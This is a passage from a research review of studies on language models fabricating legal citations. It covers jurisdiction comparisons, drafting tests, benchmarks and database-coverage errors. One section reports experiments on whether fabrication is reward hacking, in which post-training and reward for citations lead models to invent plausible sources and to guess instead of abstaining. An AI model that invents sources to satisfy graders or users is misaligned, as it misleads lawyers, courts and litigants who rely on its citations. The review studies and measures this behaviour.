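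The effect of legal tradition is harder to isolate. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could give the legal outcome of the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. When the question named one jurisdiction, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right on 95% of Chinese questions, 90% of Californian ones and 57% of German ones. China and Germany both have code-based systems, so the split between codes and case law cannot explain the gap between their scores. The mix of languages and countries in the training text is a more likely cause. Meta's much larger Llama 3.3 scored 95–97% on all three.

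The best models answered nearly every single-jurisdiction question correctly but were much worse at citing the supporting law. The larger models scored between 46 and 68 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of their citations that were right with the share of expected sources they named. They also mixed up jurisdictions. When asked to match each conclusion to its legal system, GPT-5.6 got all three matches right on only 44% of the questions, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8.

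### Comparisons among American states

American states share a language and a federal framework, so comparing them avoids several of these complications. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the income limits that apply to pregnant women, infants and parents under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The questions covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and within each group only the name of the state changed. Without search, the models were right in 48–68% of responses about pregnant women and infants, but only 21–28% of responses about parents.

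Some wrong answers were real income limits from other states. For infants in New Mexico, GPT-5.6 gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level. Feng asked each question twice and counted a substitution only if both answers were the same and the figure had not been the state's own limit at any time since 2018. There were substitutions on 25 of 153 items for GPT-5.6 and 10 for Claude. Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's limit raised the totals to 47 and 37. The stricter count excludes, for example, Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018.

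The parent limits show the effect of changing law. Many states set them in dollars, so their value as a percentage of the poverty level changes every year. Each model repeatedly gave an outdated figure for 12 or 13 of the 51 parent limits, but for only one to six of the pregnancy or infant limits. Sources also report parent limits in two different ways, which led to wrong answers on some items, but accepting either version would raise accuracy on the parent limits only to roughly 40%.

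No one has compared either model's errors with the size of the state, but an earlier test offers some evidence. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models from 2024 on yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in each state. Their closed-book F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false positives and missed positives, ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. Louisiana is the only state with a civil law tradition, but its unemployment insurance follows the same federal scheme as other states', so that tradition is unlikely to explain its low score.

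Retrieval raised the score by 0.30 for Idaho but only 0.05 for California. Across states, the gain tended to be smaller where the population was larger (a correlation of −0.40). Models may already be more accurate on large states' laws without retrieval, which would leave less room for improvement. However, Mississippi, which is not a large state, had the best closed-book score. Search may also work less well on large states' laws.

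The answers used to measure accuracy came from a survey by the U.S. Department of Labor. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that the survey omitted many valid provisions, and that correcting for this raised one research tool's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. If the omissions are more common for some states than others, they could distort the ranking of states.

### Which explanations remain

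| Comparison | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Three cities, *Place Matters* | Facts, language, common law tradition | Amount of text, organisation of the law, state or national level |
| Statutes and precedents in Japan, Choi and colleagues | Country, language, exam questions, models | Type of source, amount of text |
| EU and Saudi law, Alrajeh | Subject, type of question, language of the question | Amount of text and its language, age of the law, amendments |
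| China, California and Germany, Yang and colleagues | Facts | Amount of text, language of the sources, legal tradition |
| American states, Feng | Wording, language, subject, date, federal framework | Amount of text, the limit itself, how often it changes |

Feng's comparison holds the most factors constant, but it is the furthest from case law because the answer is a percentage rather than a citation. Among the comparisons that test citations, Alrajeh's comes closest to separating language from knowledge of the law, though it covers only two statutes.

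The amount of available text is the most plausible remaining explanation for the Saudi results and the Sydney tenancy statute, but none of these researchers measured it. Population is a crude substitute for it. A better test would count how many documents in a large public collection of web text mention each state's rule, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and compare those counts with the errors in a design like Feng's.

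Error rates from separate national tests can't be compared directly, because researchers select questions so differently. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three models agreed about both the answer and the sources, which removed many of the hardest. In their test of Chinese law, Zhou and colleagues kept only those fixed-answer questions that six models failed on every attempt. At least one error then appeared in 89–99% of runs, even though the systems had search tools. Comparing the two sets of results could therefore mislead readers about how well models know Chinese law.

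The Canadian evidence has a similar limit. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin et al., 2026) found that the retrieved documents did not support 8–29% of the claims in models' answers, but it did not test models without retrieval. It also excluded Quebec because the province follows civil law. Including Quebec would have allowed a comparison of legal traditions within one country, although language differences would have complicated the result. Law360 Canada reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases between January 2024 and March 2026. Turning that count into an error rate, or comparing it with another country's, would require knowing how many citations lawyers and litigants took from AI tools.

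## What newer models cite when they draft or recall authorities

Dahl and colleagues chose the cases they asked models about. A model drafting a court document chooses its own authorities, so it can stick to famous cases and avoid those it recalls poorly. Its fabrication rate therefore depends on both which cases it cites and how much law it has learned.

### Eight ChatGPT models drafting the same documents

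Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that OpenAI released between late 2023 and November 2025, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each was at some point the default for free ChatGPT users. To write the prompts, the researchers collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations and worked out what a user might have typed to get them. One prompt describes a plaintiff's finances, asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving her court fees, and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

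The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, or about eleven per document. The researchers checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw. Their rates cover only fabrication, which includes mismatched names. One citation gave *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The lowest rate, 1.23%, came from a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, fabricated 6.57%. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude only that the rates of free and low-cost models are probably not improving.

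These rates may be higher than a typical user would see, because every prompt comes from a document in which an AI tool had already failed. The prompts may also overlap in legal topic, since the two that the paper prints ask for the same kind of objection and differ only in the plaintiff's circumstances. The paper describes search tools only for a separate test of automated citation checking, so the models probably drafted without them.

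When Dahl and colleagues named the case, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong reporter citation 64% to 94% of the time, depending on the court level. When the model chose the cases itself, about 25% of its citations were wrong. The prompts and exact releases differ, but the gap is so large that GPT-3.5 was probably citing mostly cases it could recall.

### From landmarks to lesser-known cases

The citation counts fit this explanation. The cases that the GPT-3.5 models cited had a median of more than 500 citations, and Liu and colleagues describe most of them as well-known landmarks. The median fell to 105 for one of the GPT-4o releases, which is still about three times the average for the state supreme court decisions that Chang and Miller followed.

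Newer models also put more citations into each document. A list of twenty cases on a narrow question probably extends beyond the landmark cases, so longer lists may be one reason for the lower median. Longer lists also keep the risk of fabrication per document high even when the rate per citation falls. Suppose an older model cites five cases and fabricates 25% of its citations, while a newer one cites twenty and fabricates 6.57%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fabrication in a document is 76% for the older model and 74% for the newer one.

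A shift toward obscure cases can raise a model's overall fabrication rate even while the model improves. The overall rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = Σ wₖ × eₖ

Here wₖ is the share of citations that go to cases in tier k, such as the landmark tier or the obscure tier, and eₖ is the error rate in that tier. The following numbers are invented.

| | Landmarks: share × error | Obscure cases: share × error | Overall |
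|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% × 2% = 1.8% | 10% × 30% = 3.0% | 4.8% |
| New model | 50% × 1% = 0.5% | 50% × 15% = 7.5% | 8.0% |

The new model makes half as many errors in each tier, yet its overall rate is two thirds higher because it cites obscure cases five times as often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The change has two parts:

change = Σ (change in eₖ) × (old wₖ) + Σ (change in wₖ) × (new eₖ)

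If the mix of cases had stayed the same, the lower error rates would have reduced the overall rate by 2.4 points, to 2.4%. The new mix adds 5.6 points, so the overall rate rises by 3.2 points. The new model is still better for a user who wants only landmark citations.

### Can the published figures test this account?

Liu and colleagues report overall error rates and median citation counts, but not separate error rates for famous and obscure cases. Their figures therefore can't show how much of any change in the error rate comes from a change in the mix of famous and obscure cases cited. They mention the shift toward less famous cases because these are harder to check, and do not claim that it caused more fabrication.

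Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the median citation count of the cases cited fell, and the fabrication rate fell from about 25% to 1.23%. If obscure cases are harder to cite correctly, the shift toward less-cited cases should have raised the fabrication rate, so GPT-4o must be much more accurate than GPT-3.5 on equally well-known cases. The drop in the overall rate may understate that improvement.

The mix is a less convincing explanation for the later rise. According to the paper, the GPT-4o models cited the most diverse set of cases, and one of them had the lowest median. GPT-5.1 fabricated more than the best GPT-4o release, although its median was no lower than the lowest in the GPT-4o family. This comparison is not conclusive, because the 1.23% and the median of 105 may belong to different GPT-4o releases. A median is also a poor measure of the most obscure citations, where most fabrication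 would be expected. GPT-5.1 could have cited both more landmarks and more very obscure cases with little change in its median.

The medians also presumably leave out invented cases, which have no citation count. Suppose half the cases a model tries to cite are landmarks and half are obscure, but it invents half of the obscure ones. Landmarks then make up two thirds of the real cases in its documents. GPT-3.5 may therefore have tried to cite obscure cases more often than its median of over 500 citations suggests.

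To test the account properly, a researcher would need a tier for every citation, including the invented ones. Invented cases have no citation counts, but the citation itself often indicates a court level and a date. A fake case cited to "F. Supp. 2d" is presented as a district court decision, and the year in parentheses gives its supposed age. The researcher could sort the 8,000 citations by purported court level and decade, calculate each model's error rate in each group, and then weight the groups the same way for all eight models. This would remove the effect of differences in what the models cite. The groups would be a rougher measure than citation counts, because some district court opinions are better known than some Supreme Court opinions.

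### Recalling the authorities a court cited

Chen and colleagues chose the cases instead of leaving the choice to the models. They built LegalCiteBench, published in May 2026, from 1,000 American opinions of the past decade in the Caselaw Access Project. Twenty-one models, the newest from 2025, answered its 23,646 questions across five tasks without search.

| Task | Questions | What the model must do | Best score out of 100 |
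|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 4,899 | List the authorities that a court cited, given a lawyer's question based on the case | 6.80 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Citation completion | 4,899 | List the remaining authorities after seeing two to four of them | 6.35 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Citation error detection | 5,474 | Find and correct a wrong volume, page or reporter, if there is one | 75.59 (SaulLM-54B) |
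| Case matching | 1,997 | Name the case behind an anonymised set of facts | 74.00 (GPT-5-mini) |
| Case verification | 6,377 | Judge whether a named case is the right authority, and correct it if not | 96.07 (Mistral-7B) |

The first two tasks use the F1 score. Precision (P) is the share of the model's citations that appear in the court's list, and recall (R) is the share of the court's list that the model finds:

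F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One retrieval question concerns a passenger in New Jersey who was charged after police searched the car without a warrant. The paper lists thirteen of the citations the court used. Ten are to *New Jersey Reports* and three to *United States Reports*, so a model that knows only the landmark U.S. Supreme Court cases on searches would miss most of the list.

Larger models did better on retrieval, but only slightly. Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 3.77.

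A real and relevant case adds nothing to the score if the court did not cite it, so a score below 7 does not mean that over 90% of the citations were fake. The model receives a question of 60 to 100 words, while the court's list covers every issue in the opinion, including some the question may not mention. Responses also could not exceed 400 tokens, which left room for perhaps twenty full citations.

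The matching rule causes further errors. It checks whether the court's citation appears as a string within the model's, or the reverse, but a Supreme Court case can have different citations in different reporters. One reference list from New Hampshire contains 135 S. Ct. 1609, which is *Rodriguez v. United States*. A model that cited the same case as 575 U.S. 348 would get no credit. The rule can also produce false matches, since the string "392 U.S. 1" is part of "392 U.S. 183", which refers to a different page.

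Chen and colleagues do not break recall down by court level or citation count. But they have released the dataset, and each reference citation identifies a reporter, so others could check whether models recall the Supreme Court cases in these lists more often than the state cases. This would be a good test of whether obscurity affects recall, because both kinds of case are cited in the same opinions and address the same questions.

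### What the misleading answer rate counts

The benchmark's most striking figure is its "misleading answer rate", which exceeds 94% for 20 of the 21 models and is 89.24% for GPT-5-mini. It covers retrieval, completion and case matching:

misleading answer rate = (responses that score 40 or less and name a specific authority) / (all responses that score 40 or less)

The rate is the share of failed responses in which a model named some authority instead of abstaining. Suppose a court cited ten cases and a model lists ten real, relevant ones, three of which the court cited. Precision and recall are both 30%, so F1 is 30 and the response counts as misleading even though the model invented nothing.

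Retrieval and completion scores are so low that nearly every response must fall under the cutoff, so the misleading answer rate for those tasks is close to the share of responses in which the model didn't abstain. An early version of the leaderboard, the *Legal Citation Benchmark* from Phala, where two of the researchers work, called a similar measure the "Hallucination Rate". "Misleading answer rate" is a better name, but readers could still mistake the figure for a fabrication rate.

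To find out what the unmatched citations were, reviewers examined a sample from the retrieval and completion tasks and sorted them into four groups:

1. authorities that do not exist or that the reviewers could not verify
2. wrong citations to real authorities
3. real authorities that do not answer the question
4. real authorities that may be relevant but are missing from the court's list

The first two groups roughly match what this reference calls fabrication, and the last two do not. Chen and colleagues do not report how many citations fell into each group, so their audit shows that the distinction matters but not what share of the citations were fabricated. LegalCiteBench is strong evidence that models rarely reproduce a court's own list, but it doesn't show how often they invent cases.

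The researchers also told three open models not to guess when unsure of a citation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters then abstained in 37.3% of its responses, up from none. Qwen3-14B rose from 10.2% to 30.1%, but Mistral-7B rose only from none to 1.7%. Abstaining prevented some bad citations, but the instruction did not help the models recall correct ones, and F1 stayed near zero for all three.

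### Are models better at checking citations?

Scores on the other three tasks are much higher. Phala's *LegalCiteBench @ ICML 2026* (2026) concludes that verification is much more reliable than generation and advises developers to use models to audit citations from a database. The advice may be sensible, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast.

In case matching, naming the wrong case earns 2 points out of 5, or 40 out of 100. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, about what they would get by naming a wrong case every time. GPT-5-mini scored 74.

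Error detection scores have a similar floor. A model gets 40 if it reports an error in a correct citation or detects a real error but gives the wrong correction. Sixteen models scored between 41 and 48. A model that always answered "no error" would get 100 on each correct paragraph and 20 on each altered one. If half the paragraphs were correct, it would average 60 and beat every model except SaulLM-54B.

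Questions in the case verification task often contain the answer. One question discusses a Utah ruling on probate, *In the Matter of the Estate of Gordon Warren Womack*, and then asks whether the lawyer can cite *Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority* for the principle. The right answer is to reject *Clayton* and name *Womack*, which takes only a comparison of the two names. So it is not surprising that Mistral-7B, a small model that scored under 3 on retrieval and completion, came first on this task.

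### Models from the second half of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the drafting experiment or LegalCiteBench on models from the second half of 2026. Two other tests cover such models, one on Thai statutes and one with multiple-choice questions about American cases.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 disputes from three Thai courts, with results up to 13 November 2026. In the closed-book part, a model had to decide each dispute and cite the statute sections that apply. The researchers then checked whether each cited section existed, using a collection of 5,912 Thai laws and their past versions. They left out citations they could not check this way, such as references to some ministerial regulations.

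| Model, closed-book | Invented sections |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

The best models had almost stopped inventing Thai statutes, even though Thai law probably takes up far less of their training text than American law does. They still cited statutes often, with Claude Fable 5.1 citing about twelve sections per dispute. Weaker models released around the same time still invented many, so release date alone is a poor guide to a model's reliability.

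The numbering of statutes can't fully explain the low rates, because a model can still invent the law itself. Of the 19,815 invented citations from all 33 models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the other 3,606 gave a non-existent section of a real law.

The models were again much better at citing sections that exist than at citing the ones the court relied on. On the latter measure, the models available only through their developers, apart from GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, had closed-book F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60. These scores are far above those on LegalCiteBench, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

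The study also shows that counting every unmatched citation as a fabrication would be misleading. With a search tool, these proprietary models had a precision of only 0.36 to 0.61, so a large share of the sections they cited were not on the court's list, but they invented almost none. The extra sections were often closely related to the right ones. When an answer cited all of the court's sections and an even larger number of others, 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's. Such answers scored above the model's average on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use.

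A section can also exist and still state the wrong law for the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the correct sections in two versions, the text in force when the court decided and the current text. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the current text lowered the answers' grade by 0.45 points out of 10. The F1 score for citations fell by only 0.04, so a check of section numbers would have missed nearly all of the decline in quality.

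The study reports invented citations by model but does not compare frequently cited statutes with rarely cited ones, so it can't show whether obscurity still predicts the few remaining errors. If a model makes almost no errors in any tier, the mix of citations hardly affects its overall error rate. It is unknown whether the best models have reached that point for American cases, whose reporter citations are harder to recall than section numbers.

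Demir's multiple-choice test of American cases, published in October 2026, gives less reason for confidence, though it used smaller and cheaper models. Even the most cautious generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, guessed in 38% of the items that had no right answer, and GLM 5.3 Flash did so in about 62%. All the generative models rejected a correct holding in fewer than 8% of the items that had one, so they leaned heavily toward answering. Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none and let them return only the letter of an option. A stronger model with time to reason might abstain more often.

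## Experiments that vary obscurity, training and the request for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared versions of the same model at different stages of training, and then changed the prompt while keeping the model fixed. Comparing successive ChatGPT releases can't show which difference changes the fabrication rate, because the releases differ in size, training text and training method. The study also varied how obscure the right answer was. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

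### Three groups of questions

There are 900 questions, 300 each in law, science and medicine. Each field has 100 questions in each of three groups. The legal groups cover only federal courts:

| Group | Legal questions |
|---|---|
| Well-known | 50 on Supreme Court cases with at least 100 citing references, 50 on court of appeals cases with at least 50 |
| Obscure but real | 100 on district court cases with 2 to 49 citing references |
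| Unanswerable | 100 for which no correct citation exists |

The real cases all date from before 2023, so the models could have seen them in training. For the unanswerable group, Naboulsi searched several databases and rejected any question whose invented authority resembled a real one.

The legal groups confound obscurity with court level, because every well-known case comes from a higher court than every obscure one. Their citation counts also nearly meet, and an appeals court case with 50 citing references is hardly more famous than a district court case with 49. The well-known scientific papers, by contrast, all have at least 1,000 citations.

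Naboulsi wanted to test whether fabrication is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal. The people or programs that grade answers during training may give higher scores to answers with sources, and an invented source can raise the score as much as a real one if the grader doesn't check it. Naboulsi predicted that training would raise fabrication most on obscure questions, where the model seldom knows the source but can easily make up a plausible one.

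### What training changes

A base model has only been pretrained, so it continues text, while a post-trained model has been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Naboulsi tested a base model and three later stages from each of three families, based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each of the twelve versions answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 responses. Naboulsi then checked the citations using database searches and an AI judge with web access, and counted a response as a fabrication if it contained at least one invented citation and as honest if it contained no citations.

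On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished models. Most of the rise came in the first stage after pretraining, when developers train the model on example answers. But the rate also rose steeply on well-known questions. The increase in odds per stage was 1.09 times as large for obscure questions as for well-known ones, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21, so the difference could be due to chance.

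Naboulsi later added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B, bringing the total to fifteen models. In the refit, fabrication on obscure questions rose from 8.1% to 44.8%, and the ratio fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). The original design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, while the expanded one had an 83% chance. The refit is therefore fair evidence that training does not raise fabrication more on obscure questions than on others.

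Base models rarely cite anything, according to the published rates for each version, but they are not more careful than finished models. The last column is the third divided by the second, and is approximate.

| Version | Responses with a citation | Responses with a fabrication | Share of citing responses with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21% | 9% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finished (Tülu 3) | 80% | 53% | 65% |
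| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 19% | 9% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, finished (Tülu 3) | 84% | 41% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5% | 3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, finished | 76% | 49% | 63% |

In two of the three families, base models that cited something were about as likely to invent a source as finished models were. Training mostly made these models cite more often. The comparison is rough, because base models may cite mainly on questions where a source is easy to recall. Still, the result is similar to a finding in the audit by Dahl and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rarely fabricated district court citations only because it usually declined to give one.

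### What the prompt changes

The first of the four prompts was the question alone. The second asked for at least two academic citations. The third asked for at least three paragraphs without mentioning sources, and the fourth told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

Asking post-trained models for citations raised their fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer raised it to only about 45%, so length explains a small part of the increase. Asking the original base models for citations lowered their rate from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they stopped citing. The refit showed almost the same rise for post-trained models, from 35.2% to 74.9%. However, the Qwen base model's rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, so the request does not lower fabrication in all base models.

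The 73.7% depends on a correction to the original plan, under which the AI judge did not re-examine citations that the databases seemed to confirm. Naboulsi checked twenty of these citations by hand and found eight fabrications, so the judge re-examined 6,852 of them. Without the correction, the rate rises from 31.7% to 57.2%. The effect of the request is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

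Asking for sources also makes post-trained models produce more citations, which gives each response more chances to contain an invented one. This accounts for a good part of the extra fabrication. In the refit, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28.

The following rates combine all three fields and all twelve versions, including the base models.

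| Group | Bare question | Citations requested | Longer answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Obscure but real | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| Unanswerable | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

For the bare question, the fabrication rate is nearly twice as high on obscure items as on well-known ones. But a well-known item with a request for citations has a higher rate than an obscure item without one, and when the prompt allows uncertainty, obscure items have a lower rate than well-known ones. Obscurity therefore can't be the only cause of fabrication, and ranking questions by obscurity alone would put many of them in the wrong order if their prompts differed.

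The request for two citations probably narrows the gap between the groups for another reason. A model that can cite the famous case correctly must still supply a second source, and the experiment did not control how obscure that source was.

Allowing models to express uncertainty reduced the share of responses with any citation from 68% to 32%. Fabrication fell more on obscure items, which suggests that models have some information about which sources they haven't learned. A classifier that read one finished model's activations could also distinguish many of the model's invented citations from real ones.

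A similar instruction had a large effect in a legal test. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models 118 civil-law questions from Taiwan's bar examination and asked for reasoning but not citations. The models still named an article of law in 71% to 96% of responses. Liao then added a sentence allowing them to reason without an article number when unsure of it. The rate fell to about 5% for three models, and their share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point. One of the three, GPT-4o-mini, had named articles in 90% of its original responses, but it expressed uncertainty about the wording of every article Liao asked it to recite.

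The fourth model, Qwen3.6 Flash, still named articles in 57% of responses. In a separate test, it identified the governing article for 42% of the questions, compared with 5% to 7% for the others, so it may have kept citing partly because it had learned more of the law.

Prompts can also direct a model to material it reproduces less reliably. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for scholarly references on 144 topics. Restricting the references to recent years cut the share that databases could confirm from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o and from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet. The dates given almost always fell within the limit, so the references looked right. Asking for a broad survey with eight references instead of five raised the confirmed share to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but lowered it from 9.0% to 2.0% for the smaller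 Qwen 2.5 14B. A lawyer who asks for recent authority from one small district makes a comparable request, although nobody has run this experiment on case law.

### The legal results

Across all versions, the legal fabrication rate was 18% for the bare question, 54% with the request for citations, 22% with the request for a longer answer and 8% when the prompt allowed uncertainty. The effect of requesting citations was 42.5 percentage points greater in post-trained models than in base models, and 40.5 points greater in the refit. With the request for citations, legal responses contained an average of 1.9 citations, more than responses in the other two fields.

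These rates may include some invented articles as well as cases. The prompt asked for "academic citations" with authors, a title and a venue even when the question was about a court case, so a model could reasonably respond with law review articles. The rate for the bare question is a better guide to invented cases, but it is lower partly because the checkers could neither confirm nor refute some legal citations.

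Naboulsi does not publish raw legal rates by group, but the coefficients of the twelve-model analysis imply the following rates for a typical question and model, with all four prompts combined.

| Legal group | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 1% | 34% |
| Obscure but real | 1% | 38% |
| Unanswerable | 13% | 80% |

The gap in fabrication between well-known and obscure legal cases is only about four points, and the data are too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. For finished models, the odds of fabrication in law are about 1.2 times as high on obscure questions as on well-known ones, compared with 1.7 times in science and 2.7 times in medicine. The small gap in law is surprising because the obscure cases also come from lower courts, which should have widened the gap if court level affects fabrication.

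The closeness of the two legal groups may be one reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, since many of the well-known medical works also needed only 50 citations. Another may be the AI judge, which had no access to CourtListener. It may have found a case's name on the web and accepted the citation without noticing a wrong volume or page. When it settled a legal citation after a single search, it called the citation real 90% of the time. If such errors are more common for obscure cases, as Niimi's results for scientific references suggest, accepting them would hide part of the gap.

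In the refit, training raised fabrication on obscure questions, relative to well-known ones, slightly more in law than in science, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimated rise on obscure legal questions alone was still substantial, and the lower end of its 95% interval was 12 percentage points.

Measurement error affects all three fields. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand to test the checking process, with no second annotator. The process caught 78% of the citations Naboulsi considered fabricated, and Naboulsi agreed with 78% of those it marked as fabricated. Partway through the work, the share of citations that the judge marked as fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Tests found no sign that this shift affected the comparison between training stages, so the differences between stages are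 more trustworthy than the individual rates. These differences apply to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, and Naboulsi tested none of the leading closed models.

### Rewarding citations directly

The results fit the reward-hacking explanation, but ordinary instruction-following would also explain them. A post-trained model that follows instructions will supply two citations whether or not it has learned any. Naboulsi acknowledges that separating the two explanations requires changing the reward during training.

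Naboulsi showed that grading answers only by the number and appearance of their citations would favour the models that fabricate more. A simple program that graded this way scored the finished OLMo model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the program was rewarding quantity. Developers' actual reward systems may work differently.

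In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. The average number of citations per response rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Responses also became longer, but citations per word rose about sixfold.

The share of responses with a usable yes or no also fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt required the answer at the end, and the software limited responses to 256 tokens, so many long responses may have been cut off before the answer.

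This is direct evidence that rewarding citations produces more of them, though it comes from a single training run. It doesn't show how many were false, because Sahoo and Shenk did not check them against a case database. They examined the case names in a sample of 84 responses. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Their software also shortened some names, so an odd name is not always the model's invention.

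### When the right authority is missing

Unanswerable questions test whether a model will say that it has no authority to offer. Demir used them in a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the holding of a case cited in a passage. To make a question unanswerable, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer.

One passage was about the remedy a court could give and cited *In re Bernal*, 207 F.3d 595. When none of the listed holdings was correct, all six generative models chose a replacement holding about whether a claim had come too late.

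Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows the two types of error for some models of each kind.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 38% | 4% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41% | 10% |
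| pplx-decider | Decision | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 86% | 2% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. Gemini 3.8 Flash balanced the two kinds of error better. A generative model's stated confidence may not help much. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% for the holdings it chose when none was right.

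Training can also change how often a model chooses a wrong holding and how often it rejects a correct one. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B chose a holding in only 22% of the questions that had no correct holding, but it also rejected 58% of the correct holdings. After Demir trained it on 10,000 questions with their correct answers, it rejected only 7% of the correct holdings, but it chose a holding in 38% of the questions that had none. Its overall accuracy still rose from 44% to 75%, so the increase in wrong choices on those questions can't be seen from that score alone.

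More reasoning might not have made the generative models more cautious. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites 2025 research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which extra training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

Many of the models contain a good deal of information about the cited cases. When Demir gave them only a case's citation, without the passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding from five options 74% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 35% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. He did not compare frequently cited cases with rarely cited ones, so it is unknown whether models guess more often about obscure cases.

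Combining two models reduced errors but made more work for people. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of the questions in a test set where some questions had no right answer. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the share fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent for human review even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

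## How gaps in legal databases make real cases look invented

Researchers usually count a citation as fabricated when they can't find it in a database. This works only if the database holds nearly every case that a model might cite. Databases most often lack obscure cases, such as unpublished trial court orders, so researchers are more likely to mistake a real case for a fake if it is obscure. A study can then find that models invent obscure cases more often than famous ones even when they don't.

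### An invented example

Suppose a model invents 5% of its citations, both when it tries to cite famous cases and when it tries to cite obscure ones. The database has a coverage of 99% for famous cases and 80% for obscure ones, coverage being the share of real authorities that it contains. If f is the true fabrication rate and c is the coverage, then

measured rate = f + (1 − f) × (1 − c)

| | Famous cases | Obscure cases |
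|---|---|---|
| True fabrication rate | 5% | 5% |
| Coverage | 99% | 80% |
| Real citations missing from the database | 0.95% | 19% |
| Measured fabrication rate | 5.95% | 24% |
| Share of unmatched citations that are fake | 84% | 21% |

The measured rate is four times as high for obscure cases solely because of gaps in the database. A researcher who knows the database's coverage, c, can recover the true rate as 1 − (1 − measured rate)/c, but a small error in c changes the result a lot. For the obscure cases, estimating coverage at 85% instead of 80% would give a fabrication rate of 10.6%, and estimating it at 76% would give zero.

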